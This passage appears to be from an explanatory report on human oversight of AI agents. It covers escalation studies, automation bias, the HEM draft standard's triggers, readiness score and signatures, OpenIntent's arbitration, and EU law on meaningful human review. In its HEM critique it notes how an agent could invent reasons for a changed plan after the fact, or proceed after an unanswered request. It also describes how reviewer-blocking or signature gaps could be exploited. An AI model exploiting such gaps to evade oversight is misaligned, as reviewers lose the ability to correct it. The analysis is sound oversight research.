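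A conversation could reach a worker in three ways. Software could escalate it because the agent couldn't solve the problem, which Wang and colleagues call a technical escalation, or because the customer had become frustrated, which they call an emotional escalation. The worker could also decide to step in.

Among the conversations the agent was allowed to handle, its use shortened the average conversation but substantially lowered customers' ratings. Workers who took over after a technical escalation preserved the quality of service, but those who took over after an emotional one were less successful. They sent fewer messages, contributed a smaller share of the conversation, and did less to ask for information and offer solutions.

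An organisation that checked only whether a person had taken over would count both kinds of case as successful escalations. The number of messages measures effort imperfectly because a short reply can solve a problem. But the workers' reduced initiative and the lower ratings suggest that many of them did less when customers arrived angry.

Timing seems to explain part of the difference. A technical escalation could happen while the customer was still calm, but an emotional one often came after several failed exchanges. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative, before the customer became frustrated, kept up more effort and limited the fall in ratings.

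This part of the study was not randomised. Workers chose when to step in and may have picked customers they thought they could help. Emotional cases were probably also harder from the start. The comparison supports escalating earlier, but it can't show how much ratings would have improved if the software had sent the same angry customers to a person sooner.

The pay scheme gave workers little reason to persevere. Before the experiment, their pay depended on both the number of conversations they handled and the quality of their service. The new scheme paid by volume for conversations the agent could handle. It did the same for technical cases, so pay alone cannot explain why workers made less effort in emotional ones.

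Early escalation could also help in disputes between AI systems, because a person can examine a contradiction before the systems act on it or gloss over it. In the medical discussions described earlier, contradictions were far more likely to go unmentioned in later rounds. But escalating at the first sign of disagreement will also interrupt people for disputes that the systems would have resolved on their own.

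### People who do not simply follow the machine

Besides showing automation bias, people can misuse advice by following it selectively. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, reports three experiments, each with between 605 and 1,345 participants. Participants overrode an algorithm's advice when other evidence contradicted it, which automation bias would not predict. But they were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence.

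The selective pattern appeared among members of the public but not in the experiment with civil servants, so it is not evidence that officials generally behave this way. If it did occur in practice, it would be hard to detect. An official might override a third of all recommendations and appear independent, while approving nearly every wrong recommendation about one ethnic group. To find the problem, an organisation would have to compare overrides across groups and check which were correct.

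Selective adherence could matter even more in a dispute, because each conclusion has a system supporting it. An arbitrator can choose the answer they already preferred and cite that system's recommendation as the reason.

Professionals can also give AI too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, while background information about the patient did. The radiologists relied too little on the predictions and treated them as independent of what they had seen for themselves. If a radiologist and an AI both notice the same shadow, the AI's agreement adds less than independent evidence would.

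An arbitrator could make the same mistake with two AI systems. If both learned from similar data, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, so the arbitrator should know how much the systems have in common. Agarwal's result is also a reason not to judge a remedy only by how much it reduces approval, since a remedy that made everyone more suspicious would have made these radiologists perform worse.

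### Which remedies have support

Asking people for their own judgment before they see the AI's is one of the better-supported ways to reduce rubber-stamping. *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 experiment, found that interfaces that make people think before relying on an AI can reduce over-reliance. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that such interfaces can take more time and that people like them less. A busy organisation might therefore reserve them for important decisions.

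Reviewers who form their own judgment first can still make the wrong final decision. Matschak's participants sometimes formed a correct opinion and then abandoned it. Warren's screening arbitrators looked at the mammograms before seeing either reader's opinion, but still overruled most of the AI's correct early warnings. Recording the first judgment is still useful because it lets an organisation see whether the AI's advice tends to correct people's mistakes or introduce new ones.

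Experiments by Vicente and Matute directly support the use of warnings, which are easy to add. Warnings work best alongside other measures, since people who were warned still followed some of the AI's mistakes. Stating the AI's error rate for the type of case under review would probably help more than a general warning.

Feedback on past decisions could plausibly help, but none of these experiments tests it properly. Beck's participants saw three wrong suggestions at the start, which is not the same as learning afterwards that the suggestions were wrong. Feedback also requires a reliable answer to compare the decision with. Someone who checks emissions figures can learn within a day that they missed an error, but a breast-screening arbitrator may have to wait three years, and a content moderator deciding a question of values may never get a clear answer.

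Planting known errors among the real cases would give reviewers quick feedback and a reason to check. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Bastani and Cachon, who argue that motivating people to check AI becomes harder and more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. Suppose, for example, that one recommendation in 100 is wrong, a careful check always finds the error, and the employer pays a bonus for each error caught. The bonus must be worth at least 100 times the effort of one check, because the reviewer makes 100 checks for every error found. If the employer adds five planted errors to every 100 real cases, the reviewer finds six errors in 105 checks, and the bonus needs to be worth only 17.5 times the effort.

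None of the studies here tests planting errors as a remedy, and doing so could have side effects. Radiologists flagged far more examinations when half of the cases were cancers than in ordinary screening, so people who expect errors may also reject more good recommendations. An organisation that tried this should include correct recommendations in the test and count false alarms as well as the errors reviewers catch. It would also need a reliable way to remove the planted errors before anyone acted on them.

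Indirect evidence supports giving reviewers fewer cases. Romeo and Conti's review links cognitive overload to automation bias. At Alibaba, workers who handed some routine conversations to the agent switched away less often from the conversations that needed a person, and for less time. A screening service could reduce the number of cases by making the AI's threshold stricter, as in the Aberdeen simulation, but it might miss some cancers. A draft standard for escalations proposes automatic fatigue scores, which could show when a reviewer has had too many cases. But fewer cases would not have helped Beck's participants with rules they didn't know, and can leave people out of practice when a difficult case arrives.

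## A draft standard for what an escalation must contain

Telecom standards specify messages between programs in more detail than messages to people, and AP2 lets a shop send a purchase back to the user without an explanation. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) is a proposal to fill this gap. It covers what must stop when an agent needs a human decision, what information the person receives, which answers they can give, and what happens if nobody replies.

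HEM has a single author, Sato, who works for MyAuberge, a Japanese company whose booking system supplies some of the examples. Sato submitted the first version on 10 May 2026 and the eighth, numbered 07, on 5 September. Anyone can submit an internet draft, and no IETF working group appears to have adopted this one. The IETF's record of the June version lists it as an individual document outside any of its publication streams, and the September version's name still begins with "draft-sato" rather than "draft-ietf", the normal prefix for adopted drafts.

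The IETF's wider work on agents is also at an early stage. The draft's appendix describes AUDIT, an effort to develop ways of auditing AI agents, as a working group that could use HEM's records. But in July the IETF had declined a request for an exploratory session, Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026). AUDIT got such a session in San Francisco in November, as Flanagan reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026). Participants at a July session on communication between agents supported forming a working group but not its proposed scope, according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*.

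The draft is unfinished. Version 05 lost the text of several core sections, which Sato restored in version 06, and version 07 still contains editing notes. The draft relies on seven companion drafts by the same author and reports no tests with people. Its choices are still worth examining because it is more specific about what a person should receive than the standards described earlier.

### From a token shortage to a request

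In the draft's most detailed example, a user asks an agent to research a subject, write a report and email all the user's clients. The job will take an estimated 95,000 tokens (the units of text used to measure AI use), but only 45,000 remain in the budget.

A separate program, the Governing Enforcement Component (the "enforcer"), decides whether to escalate, rather than the agent. It compares the estimate with the budget and stops the job before it begins. While a request is pending, the enforcer rejects every attempt to change the object in question, such as a booking or a document, even if the organisation's policy would normally allow it. The agent can still read records and make plans.

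A complete pause suits a batch of emails but could harm a running network. Each pause applies to one object, while agents working on other objects continue. In the network slice example, HEM might freeze the delayed transport update while the radio and admission loops continued. An organisation can avoid such a partial freeze by setting some monitored limits to notify a person without pausing anything.

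The enforcer then sends a structured request with up to 26 top-level fields. These matter most to the person deciding:

| Question | What the request contains |
|---|---|
| Why has the agent stopped? | The type of trigger, its details and, where a policy required the escalation, a reference to the reason for that policy |
| What did the agent want to do? | Its goal, the action it requested, its type of reasoning and its stated confidence |
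| What is the current situation? | The object's state and the actions the agent could take after approval |
| How reliable has the agent been? | A trust score and its recent trend |
| Who can decide, and by when? | An ordered list of people and a time limit for each |

The enforcer signs the completed request.

### Two context packages

For a token shortage, the request must also include an Execution Options Package. This lists the points at which the agent could sensibly stop:

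| Stopping point | Tokens needed | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|
| Research finished | 40,000 | Yes |
| Report written | 60,000 | No |
| Emails sent | 95,000 | No |

The user can stop after the research, upgrade to a more expensive plan, or wait seven hours for the budget to reset. The package recommends stopping after the research.

This summary is useful, but it omits two facts that could change the decision: the price of the upgrade it links to and the number of tokens the user will have after the reset. If that number is at least 95,000, waiting would complete the whole job at no extra cost. A user who isn't in a hurry would probably prefer that to research without a report.

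The Observation Context Package is for an agent that comes across evidence of serious harm or lawbreaking, such as money laundering. It contains the type of concern, a summary of the evidence, the applicable laws and any deadline for reporting to the authorities. To protect privacy, the summary must describe patterns and leave out personal data. A compliance officer might read that a series of payments fits a known laundering pattern, but would not see the payments. To check the claim, the officer must open the underlying session records, which the package references.

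### Six answers, but no simple refusal

HEM defines six types of decision.

| Decision | Effect | What the person must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The action goes ahead if policy also permits it | Usually nothing further |
| Approve with constraints | The action goes ahead within limits, if policy permits it | The limits |
| Redirect | The agent takes a different action, if policy permits it | The alternative action |
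| Terminate | The session ends and the agent loses its authorisation | A written reason, including the safety grounds |
| Defer | The person gets more time, once | The length of the extension and a reason |
| Approve with payment | The agent gets a larger budget | The amount and a reference that proves its authorisation |

The last type applies only to budget problems. Other triggers also restrict the choice. In the token example, the June version does not allow plain approval because the budget cannot cover the whole job.

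If the organisation's policy forbids an action, it stays forbidden even after a person approves it. This stops a tired or deceived person from authorising a forbidden action, but an arbitrator who thinks the policy is wrong has to get somebody to change it.

None of the six types is a simple "no". A seventh, deny, exists only for requests that seek clarification or confirmation before an action, and Sato says its status is still undecided. For other requests, a person who thinks the action is wrong but has no better one to suggest must end the entire session and justify this on safety grounds. Approval requires no explanation except in medicine, aviation and nuclear power, where the person must give written reasons. The participants in Beck's experiment rejected fewer values when rejection meant extra work, and HEM could discourage refusals in the same way.

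The person also cannot ask the agent a question, and deferring gives them more time but no new information. Sato evidently expected this situation, because one of the standard categories for written reasons is that there was too little information to approve. An arbitrator in this situation needs the missing facts more than a way to record that they were missing.

### Recorded reasons and signatures

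A written explanation becomes a Decision Rationale Record, which nobody can edit. The enforcer must check that the required fields are there but must not judge their quality, so an explanation such as "looks fine" would pass. In the June version, Sato warned that approving everything without substantive review was not the effective oversight required by Article 14 of the EU AI Act, and advised organisations to monitor the quality of the reasons. The September version leaves the distinction between genuine and nominal oversight for a later document. An editing note raises the possibility of restoring the fuller advice.

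The person's signature on the decision covers only the request's identifier, their own identifier, the type of decision and the time. By itself, the signature proves that they approved a request but doesn't show what the request was for. Anyone relying on the approval therefore also has to check the enforcer's signature on the original request. AP2 links its mandates to the shop's checkout for much the same reason.

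Neither of the two signatures covers the constraints or the alternative action that the person adds. In one of the draft's examples, an oncologist approves the next cycle of chemotherapy, but only within a certain period. If someone altered the period before the decision reached the enforcer, both signatures would still be valid. Extending the person's signature to cover the whole decision would fix this.

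### When nobody answers

Each person on the list has at least 60 seconds to respond. By default, the enforcer sends a reminder after five minutes of silence and treats three unanswered reminders as a timeout. The organisation must decide in advance whether the enforcer then contacts the next person, suspends the object, ends the session or approves the action automatically. If nobody on the list responds, the enforcer can only suspend the object or end the session, and it suspends the object by default.

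This is safer than ETSI's pause points, where a loop can continue when the time limit expires. HEM prohibits automatic approval for high-value actions and for actions that a policy has sent to a person, but does not expressly prohibit it when an agent has asked for help. An agent could say it was unsure about a low-value action, receive no reply and go ahead anyway.

### No trigger for two agents in conflict

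HEM has ten trigger classes.

| Trigger class | What causes the escalation |
|---|---|
| Policy routing | A policy requires human approval for the action |
| Agent uncertainty | The agent declares that it needs human judgment |
| Proximity threshold | A monitored value, state or pattern of events reaches a preset limit |
| Mission validity failure | The larger task is suspended, abandoned or has failed |
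| Jurisdictional conflict | No permitted action satisfies the laws of every relevant jurisdiction |
| Absolute harm observed | The agent finds evidence of an extreme harm, such as child sexual abuse material |
| Legal violation observed | The agent finds evidence of illegal activity |
| Resource exhaustion anticipated | The estimated cost exceeds the budget before work begins |
| Resource exhaustion in progress | Spending reaches a warning level |
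| Budget exhausted | Nothing is left to spend |

None of these is a conflict between two agents, though such a conflict could indirectly cause an escalation. In the telecom example, where two programs keep moving a user back and forth between cells, a network could treat repeated handovers as a pattern that triggers a request. But the trigger's details may include only the limit's identifier and type, the condition met and the time. The arbitrator would learn that the user kept switching cells, but not which two programs caused it or what each program's goal was.

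The rest of the request would not make up for this, because it has room for only one agent's goal, confidence and trust score. If a second agent objected while the request was pending, the enforcer would reject any change that agent tried to make. The enforcer can add later triggers to an open request, but the draft does not require it to include the second agent's reasons.

The draft standard's closest match to a dispute between AI systems is a conflict between jurisdictions. The person receives a description of the conflict, the text of each jurisdiction's requirement and a list of ways to resolve it. Both sides therefore appear in the same format. The June version also prohibits plain approval, which makes sense for any dispute because "approve" doesn't indicate which side the person chose.

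In the June version's example, an agent finds that a proposed contract amendment conflicts with consumer protection law in one jurisdiction. Sato writes that no single amendment can satisfy both requirements, yet the company's lawyer resolves the conflict by directing the agent to one that does. Unless this contradiction is a mistake, the software wrongly classified the conflict as irreconcilable, and the lawyer found a solution because the format did not limit the choice to the two sides.

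Developers can add their own trigger classes to HEM, so they could create one for disputes between agents by adapting the jurisdictional summary. It would need an entry for each agent giving its proposed action, goal, evidence and specific objection to the other agent's position. It would also need the simple refusal that HEM mostly lacks.

HEM does cover an agent's conflict with its own earlier plan. If an agent declares one action and then attempts another, the enforcer blocks the new action and sends a person a record of the options the agent considered and its reasons for rejecting them. Sato acknowledges that an agent could invent these reasons afterwards. The enforcer can check that the earlier plans cited in the record exist, but not that the agent considered the alternatives. An arbitrator reading two agents' explanations would have this problem with both.

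### A score for the reviewer's readiness

HEM also tries to detect rubber-stamping. Before accepting an approval, the enforcer calculates a Human Readiness Score between 0 and 1. The score is a weighted average of five components, each also between 0 and 1:

- Response time scores 1 if it matches the person's usual speed in that session and 0 if it falls below three seconds.
- Variety of decisions drops to 0 after ten identical decisions in a row.
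- Written reasons are scored by how often the person supplies them when HEM recommends it.
- Session length scores 1 for the first quarter of the permitted time, then falls steadily to 0 at the limit.
- Emotional signals lower the score if response times vary widely, the written reasons contain negative language, or the person reports being upset.

Suppose two reviewers are 90 minutes into sessions with a 120-minute limit. Both have approved every request, and neither shows any emotional signals. The first spends less than three seconds on each request and gives no reasons. The second works at a normal speed but pastes the same sentence into every explanation. The organisation recommends written reasons for all approvals.

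| Component | Weight | Fast reviewer | Boilerplate reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Variety of decisions | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Written reasons | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| Session length | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Emotional signals | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| **Readiness score** | | **0.22** | **0.67** |

The session component is 0.33 because the score falls from 1 at 30 minutes to 0 at 120 minutes, and a third of that period remains.

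By default, a score below 0.55 produces a warning in the audit log. A score below 0.40 blocks further approvals if there is another sign of fatigue, such as three approvals in a row in under ten seconds each. The fast reviewer is therefore blocked. The boilerplate reviewer scores just below 0.70, the level the draft calls nominal, but triggers neither a warning nor a block.

The score measures how a person behaves, not whether their decisions are right, so a careful reviewer who checked every request and found no errors could also score 0.67. The quality of their written reasons would not affect the score, because the enforcer only counts explanations.

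It can even miss fast approvals. Someone who takes five seconds per request from the start has a five-second baseline, so they get the full score for response time. If they give no written reasons and everything else is as above, they score 0.47, which produces a warning but no block.

HEM's treatment of written reasons is a more serious weakness. HEM recommends them for approvals with constraints but leaves them optional for most plain approvals. Unless the organisation asks for more, a person who gives only plain approvals never omits reasons where HEM recommends them. If the software counts this as a perfect record, the fast reviewer's score rises from 0.22 to 0.42, just above the level at which HEM blocks approvals.

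The emotional component can also penalise good work. A reviewer who decides easy cases quickly and spends several minutes on hard ones will have widely varying response times, and one who explains why an action is dangerous may use negative language. Each signal lowers the score by only 0.05, but an organisation should want both behaviours from a reviewer.

A block lasts 30 minutes by default. In the draft's example, a purchasing agent sends 47 confirmation requests in 90 minutes. By the 40th approval, the reviewer's response time has fallen from 45 seconds to less than three, so the enforcer imposes a break.

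Another rule could cancel that break. Sato worries that an attacker might flood a reviewer with requests to get the reviewer blocked at a critical moment. If a single agent session sent more than 40% of the requests that lowered the score in the last 15 minutes, the enforcer must record a suspected attack and not impose the break. In the purchasing example, one agent sends all the requests, about eight every 15 minutes. Depending on which requests the enforcer counts, it could record ordinary fatigue as an attack and let the reviewer continue.

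The score may help an organisation decide whose work to check. It could examine a sample of the fast reviewer's approvals. It could also plant errors among the requests, which would test the boilerplate reviewer too. But a low score is weak evidence that someone's decisions were wrong, and a high score shouldn't count as proof of real oversight.

### The recommended option

For budget shortages, the Execution Options Package must name a recommended option. In other requests that offer a choice, the enforcer can mark one option as recommended but doesn't have to.

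HEM's other rules are meant to avoid influencing the choice. A request can offer between two and five options, in random or alphabetical order. Each option needs a plain description of its consequences and a statement of whether the person can undo it. The description may state that an action will delete a booking, but may not add "unfortunately". For the non-returnable running shoes, a statement that the user could not undo the purchase would have been more useful than anything in the agent's signed mandate.

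It is odd to ban the word "unfortunately" but allow a label that marks one option as the best. The label probably has more influence, since evaluators in Lane's study agreed with an AI's verdicts much more often after seeing them. The package also has no field for the AI's reasoning, so the user has little to check the recommendation against.

The rule for choosing the recommendation is also unclear. The enforcer should recommend the workable option that delivers the most value, but the package describes value in words, and only for the stopping points. In the token example, the enforcer recommends stopping after the research, although upgrading would complete the whole job and waiting might too. An enforcer that followed the rule literally might often recommend an upgrade. That would benefit a company that sells upgrades, and the user couldn't tell whether the company's interest had affected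 the advice.

The requirement also conflicts with HEM's general rule that no option should carry the label when none is clearly best. The budget package must name one even if two options are almost equally good. In that situation, BoardroomAI would consult a person because the result depends on their priorities.

For a token shortage, a recommendation saves time and a bad one seldom does much harm. In a dispute between two agents, labelling one option as recommended would make that side's position the default, so the arbitrator should see the label only after forming a first opinion. An organisation could test how much the label matters by leaving it out of a random half of its requests and comparing the decisions. HEM's logs would help with this, since they record both the recommended option and the one the person selects.

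### The ban on summaries

HEM prohibits any service that delivers a request from changing, redacting or summarising it. A messaging app that shortened an escalation could hide a contradiction, as the summary did in the skull case, and a dishonest operator could leave out an awkward fact.

But the ban applies only to delivery, and by then the enforcer has already summarised the agent's intentions, the state of the object and any evidence of wrongdoing. Privacy rules prohibit the enforcer from sending the agent's full declaration. The signature shows that nobody has changed the summary since the enforcer signed it, not that the summary was accurate. If the enforcer left out a crucial caveat, the delivery service would have to pass on the misleading version unchanged.

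The June version also lets plain messaging services forward requests without checking the signature, and Sato warns that the guarantee then does not cover delivery to the person. A booking agent in the wider project delivers its messages through WhatsApp and LINE.

The drawback of the ban is that the person receives a lot of material. At least seven of the 26 fields are identifiers or signatures, which an auditor needs but a decision-maker doesn't. The reviewer in the purchasing example gets a new request about every two minutes. HEM does not specify a screen layout, so an app could presumably show the important fields first and the identifiers last. It is less clear whether an app may hide a field until the person asks for it, or hold back a recommendation until they have formed an opinion, because either might count as redaction.

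In one case, the ban makes the draft contradict itself. The readiness score must not be shown to the person it describes, but once the enforcer has detected fatigue, later requests in that session must include the score, and the delivery service is not allowed to remove it.

A better rule would permit a summary as long as the full request came with it. The summary should identify who or what wrote it and link each statement to the field it came from. The person could then read only the summary in easy cases and the full request in hard ones. They might still miss an omission, but an auditor could find it by comparing the summary with the request.

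### OpenIntent's simpler request

OpenIntent's *Governance & Arbitration*, the documentation for a software toolkit that coordinates agents, describes a much shorter request. An agent that meets ambiguity or a conflict gives a reason and can add a list of labelled options. In the example, the budget conflicts with the quality requirement, and the options are to prioritise the budget, prioritise quality or compromise.

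| | HEM | OpenIntent |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a request | Ten trigger classes, applied by separate software | An agent asks for arbitration |
| Work during the wait | Usually stops for the object concerned | Continues on other parts of the task by default |
| Information sent | Up to 26 top-level fields, some with further details | A reason and, in the main example, labelled options |
| Who decides | A designated person | A person or an agent with higher authority |
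| What the record contains | The signed decision and sometimes written reasons | The decision, its rationale and who made it |
| If nobody answers | The next person, suspension, termination or, in some cases, automatic approval | The request expires |

OpenIntent's request states what the dispute is about more clearly than HEM does. An arbitrator can see immediately that money conflicts with quality, whereas HEM would spread the same problem over several fields or leave it out. OpenIntent also includes an option to compromise, since neither side may be entirely right.

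The arbitrator cannot choose sensibly without knowing how far over budget the project is and what the cheaper version would lose. The agent could include this in its reason, but the format doesn't require it to. The format may be enough for a small, reversible choice. For anything expensive, the request needs to include at least the effects of each option, whether the person can undo it, and a link to the evidence. HEM covers all of these in some form.

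Letting other work continue avoids HEM's long pauses, but it can undermine the decision. If a writing agent carries on with a long report while a person considers a smaller budget, the agent may spend the money before the person answers. An organisation can reduce this risk by setting rules on the OpenIntent server that block an agent from marking a task as complete without approval, or that reject status changes once spending exceeds a limit.

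OpenIntent also lets developers specify what happens when two agents produce conflicting results, a case that none of HEM's triggers covers. In the sample code, a coordinating agent merges the results without involving a person and records that it has combined both agents' findings. Merging might work for two lists of sources, but not when two agents disagree about which way a bone has rotated. A developer could request arbitration at this point instead.

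Another agent might still make the decision. The record identifies whoever decided (in the example, by an administrator's email address), but the status is "decided" whether that was a person or an agent. An organisation that counted its decided requests would not know how many a human had considered.

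## European law: when human review counts as real

Two European Union laws affect whether a person's decision counts as real oversight, and unlike HEM, which is only a draft, they are binding. The AI Act regulates how companies design and use certain AI systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that software makes alone. The AI Act's oversight duties do not apply yet, so the rulings on human review are based on the GDPR.

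### What the AI Act requires

The oversight duties cover high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, credit scoring or identifying people by their faces. Others are high-risk because they are regulated products, such as many medical devices, or safety components of such products. The company that develops a system is its provider, and the organisation that uses it is its deployer.

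Article 14 is addressed to the provider. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It must also enable the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much (the Act uses the term "automation bias");
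- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

These are abilities, so an overseer who never overrides the system does not break Article 14, but a design that makes refusal difficult might. HEM offers no simple way to refuse most requests and would probably need one before a provider could rely on it for Article 14.

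The Act comes closest to describing a context package in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law. According to the version reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, high-risk systems should include mechanisms to "guide and inform" the overseer about whether, when and how to intervene. The recital does not list the information this requires.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. To see why separate confirmation matters, suppose each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%. If the second person sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the figure stays at 20%.

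The rule exists because an incorrect match can have serious consequences, according to the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The recital also suggests that automatic log entries could be enough to record the two checks, although a log entry shows only that two people confirmed the match, not that either examined the faces. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

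The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, as Article 79 defines it, they must suspend its use. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, though a breast-screening service may need three years to learn that an arbitrator dismissed a cancer.

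### What applies now

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to listed uses, such as hiring, from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's statement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms the new dates.

| Rule | When it applies |
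|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR, on automated decisions | Since May 2018 |
| Article 4 of the AI Act, on staff's understanding of AI | Since February 2025, but weaker since July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities and already on the market | By 2 August 2030 |

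Private companies may avoid the new duties for longer. If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the rules for high-risk systems will apply to it only after a significant change to its design. The European Union's regulation extends this exemption to new units of the same model. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2029 that falls outside Articles 14 and 26 because the provider first sold that model in 2027.

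Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but since July they have not had to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level.

### Awareness of bias, and how to prove it

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that Article 14 identifies a real problem but handles it badly. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and they know of no earlier EU law that explicitly names one. But the Act only requires providers to enable people to remain aware of it. A provider could treat this as a duty to display a notice, but in Vicente and Matute's experiments, people who had received a warning still followed some of the AI's mistakes.

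Laux and Ruschemeier's second objection is that the Act mentions automation bias only in the article on providers' duties, although deployers also influence it. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training, working conditions and how far staff are held accountable for their decisions. All of these can contribute to the bias. They think courts could read a similar duty for deployers into Article 26, even though it does not state one, because an overseer who knows nothing about the bias hardly has the "necessary" training.

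The third objection is that automation bias is hard to prove. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single mistake can have many causes. A reviewer who catches half of all errors also misses half, so one missed error is almost no evidence of bias. Ten independent misses in a row would be stronger evidence, since that reviewer would miss all ten only about once in a thousand times. But a lawsuit often concerns one decision, and repeating the work as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists, who could examine the training materials and the time stamps of decisions.

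The right decision is also sometimes unclear. In an example they borrow from other researchers, a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80%. An overseer might still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not make the provider's threshold decisive. With groups this small, inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. If the overseer leaves the list unchanged, we cannot tell from the numbers alone whether they deferred to the system or made a defensible judgement.

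Some systems may avoid Article 14. The Act exempts certain systems from the high-risk category if the provider itself concludes that they pose no significant risk, for example because they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people can still rely too much on a tool meant only to support a decision.

The Act's wording answers part of this criticism. Awareness is only one of the five abilities, and oversight must be effective overall. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves use this to argue that a provider must do more than display a warning. Requiring providers simply to reduce automation bias would also have a drawback, since the easiest way to do so is to make people distrust the system. Warren's arbitrators already overruled most of the AI's early warnings of cancer. Laux and Ruschemeier recognise this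 danger and propose that technical standards refer to current research on all relevant biases.

Proof would be easier if authorities tested the oversight arrangement instead of trying to reconstruct one person's state of mind. They could, for example, plant known errors among the cases. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess a requirement such as effective oversight, so regulators would have to develop new ones. Courts could also make the organisation prove that its review is real, as a Dutch court did with Uber.

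### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on consent. The main question for human review is what "solely" means.

Official EU guidelines on Article 22 partly explain when human review counts as real. In a passage quoted by Zwenneblog (2022), a Leiden University law blog, a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the process and takes other factors into account in the final decision. The person's involvement must be more than symbolic, and the guidelines also expect them to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

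Uber's process seemed to satisfy this. Its software looked for signs of fraud by drivers. Uber deactivated an account only after two employees of its risk team had agreed, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling. The Amsterdam District Court accepted that people made these decisions. EU Law Analysis (2021), a legal blog, explains that the drivers had not contested Uber's description of the process, and that Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven. The court had therefore not tested whether the review was real.

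The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion on 4 April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber again relied on its risk team in Kraków, which it said had investigated each case manually after a fraud signal. But Uber did not show that this review was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

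Turner (2023), a barrister, confirms that the appeal court overturned the earlier finding and held that the decisions were solely automated. WageIndicator's summary also states that people were meaningfully involved in every case, but this appears to repeat the 2021 finding.

Because Uber relied on its employees' review, it had to show what they did. The court did not need to prove that they had rubber-stamped anything. Requiring the company to show this makes it easier for the people affected to challenge a decision, since they seldom have access to a company's internal records. But it does not fully answer Laux and Ruschemeier, because a company with thorough records could pass such a test even if its reviewers studied every case but still trusted the software too much.

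The court issued two other rulings that day, which reveal less about human review. One concerned how Uber matches drivers with passengers, sets prices and calculates ratings. The other concerned its rival Ola's "fraud probability score", earning profiles and allocation of rides. According to WageIndicator, the Ola case depended on whether decisions affected drivers significantly and whether Ola could withhold information, not on what a human reviewer had done.

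In all three cases the drivers wanted information, and Metikoš (2023) reports in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court largely granted their requests to know how the companies' algorithms worked. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court found that it had failed to carry out the order, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, published by the drivers' union ADCU.

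### Records that might have been enough

The court did not publish a list of acceptable records, but one can infer several from its objections and the EU guidelines.

| Record | What it would help to prove |
|---|---|
| The evidence each employee opened besides the fraud signal | The employee considered something other than the software's conclusion |
| The driver's explanation and the employee's response to it | The driver had a chance to change the outcome |
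| Each employee's opinion, saved before they saw the other's | Two people made separate judgements |
| The employees' training and their power to restore an account | They were able to reject the software's conclusion |
| The number of fraud signals the team rejected, with reasons | They sometimes used that power |

Suppose the software flags a driver for taking a long detour, and the driver's account is suspended. If a reviewer opens the map, finds that a road was closed and restores the account, that is strong evidence of a real review. If the road was open and the driver had no explanation, the reviewer can agree with the software and still leave good evidence of a real review, because the record shows what they checked.

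No single record would show conclusively whether human review was real. A team might reject few signals because the software is accurate. Short reviews are also ambiguous, as those in Aberdeen were. A written reason is stronger evidence if it mentions a fact specific to the case.

### Review that comes too late or changes nothing

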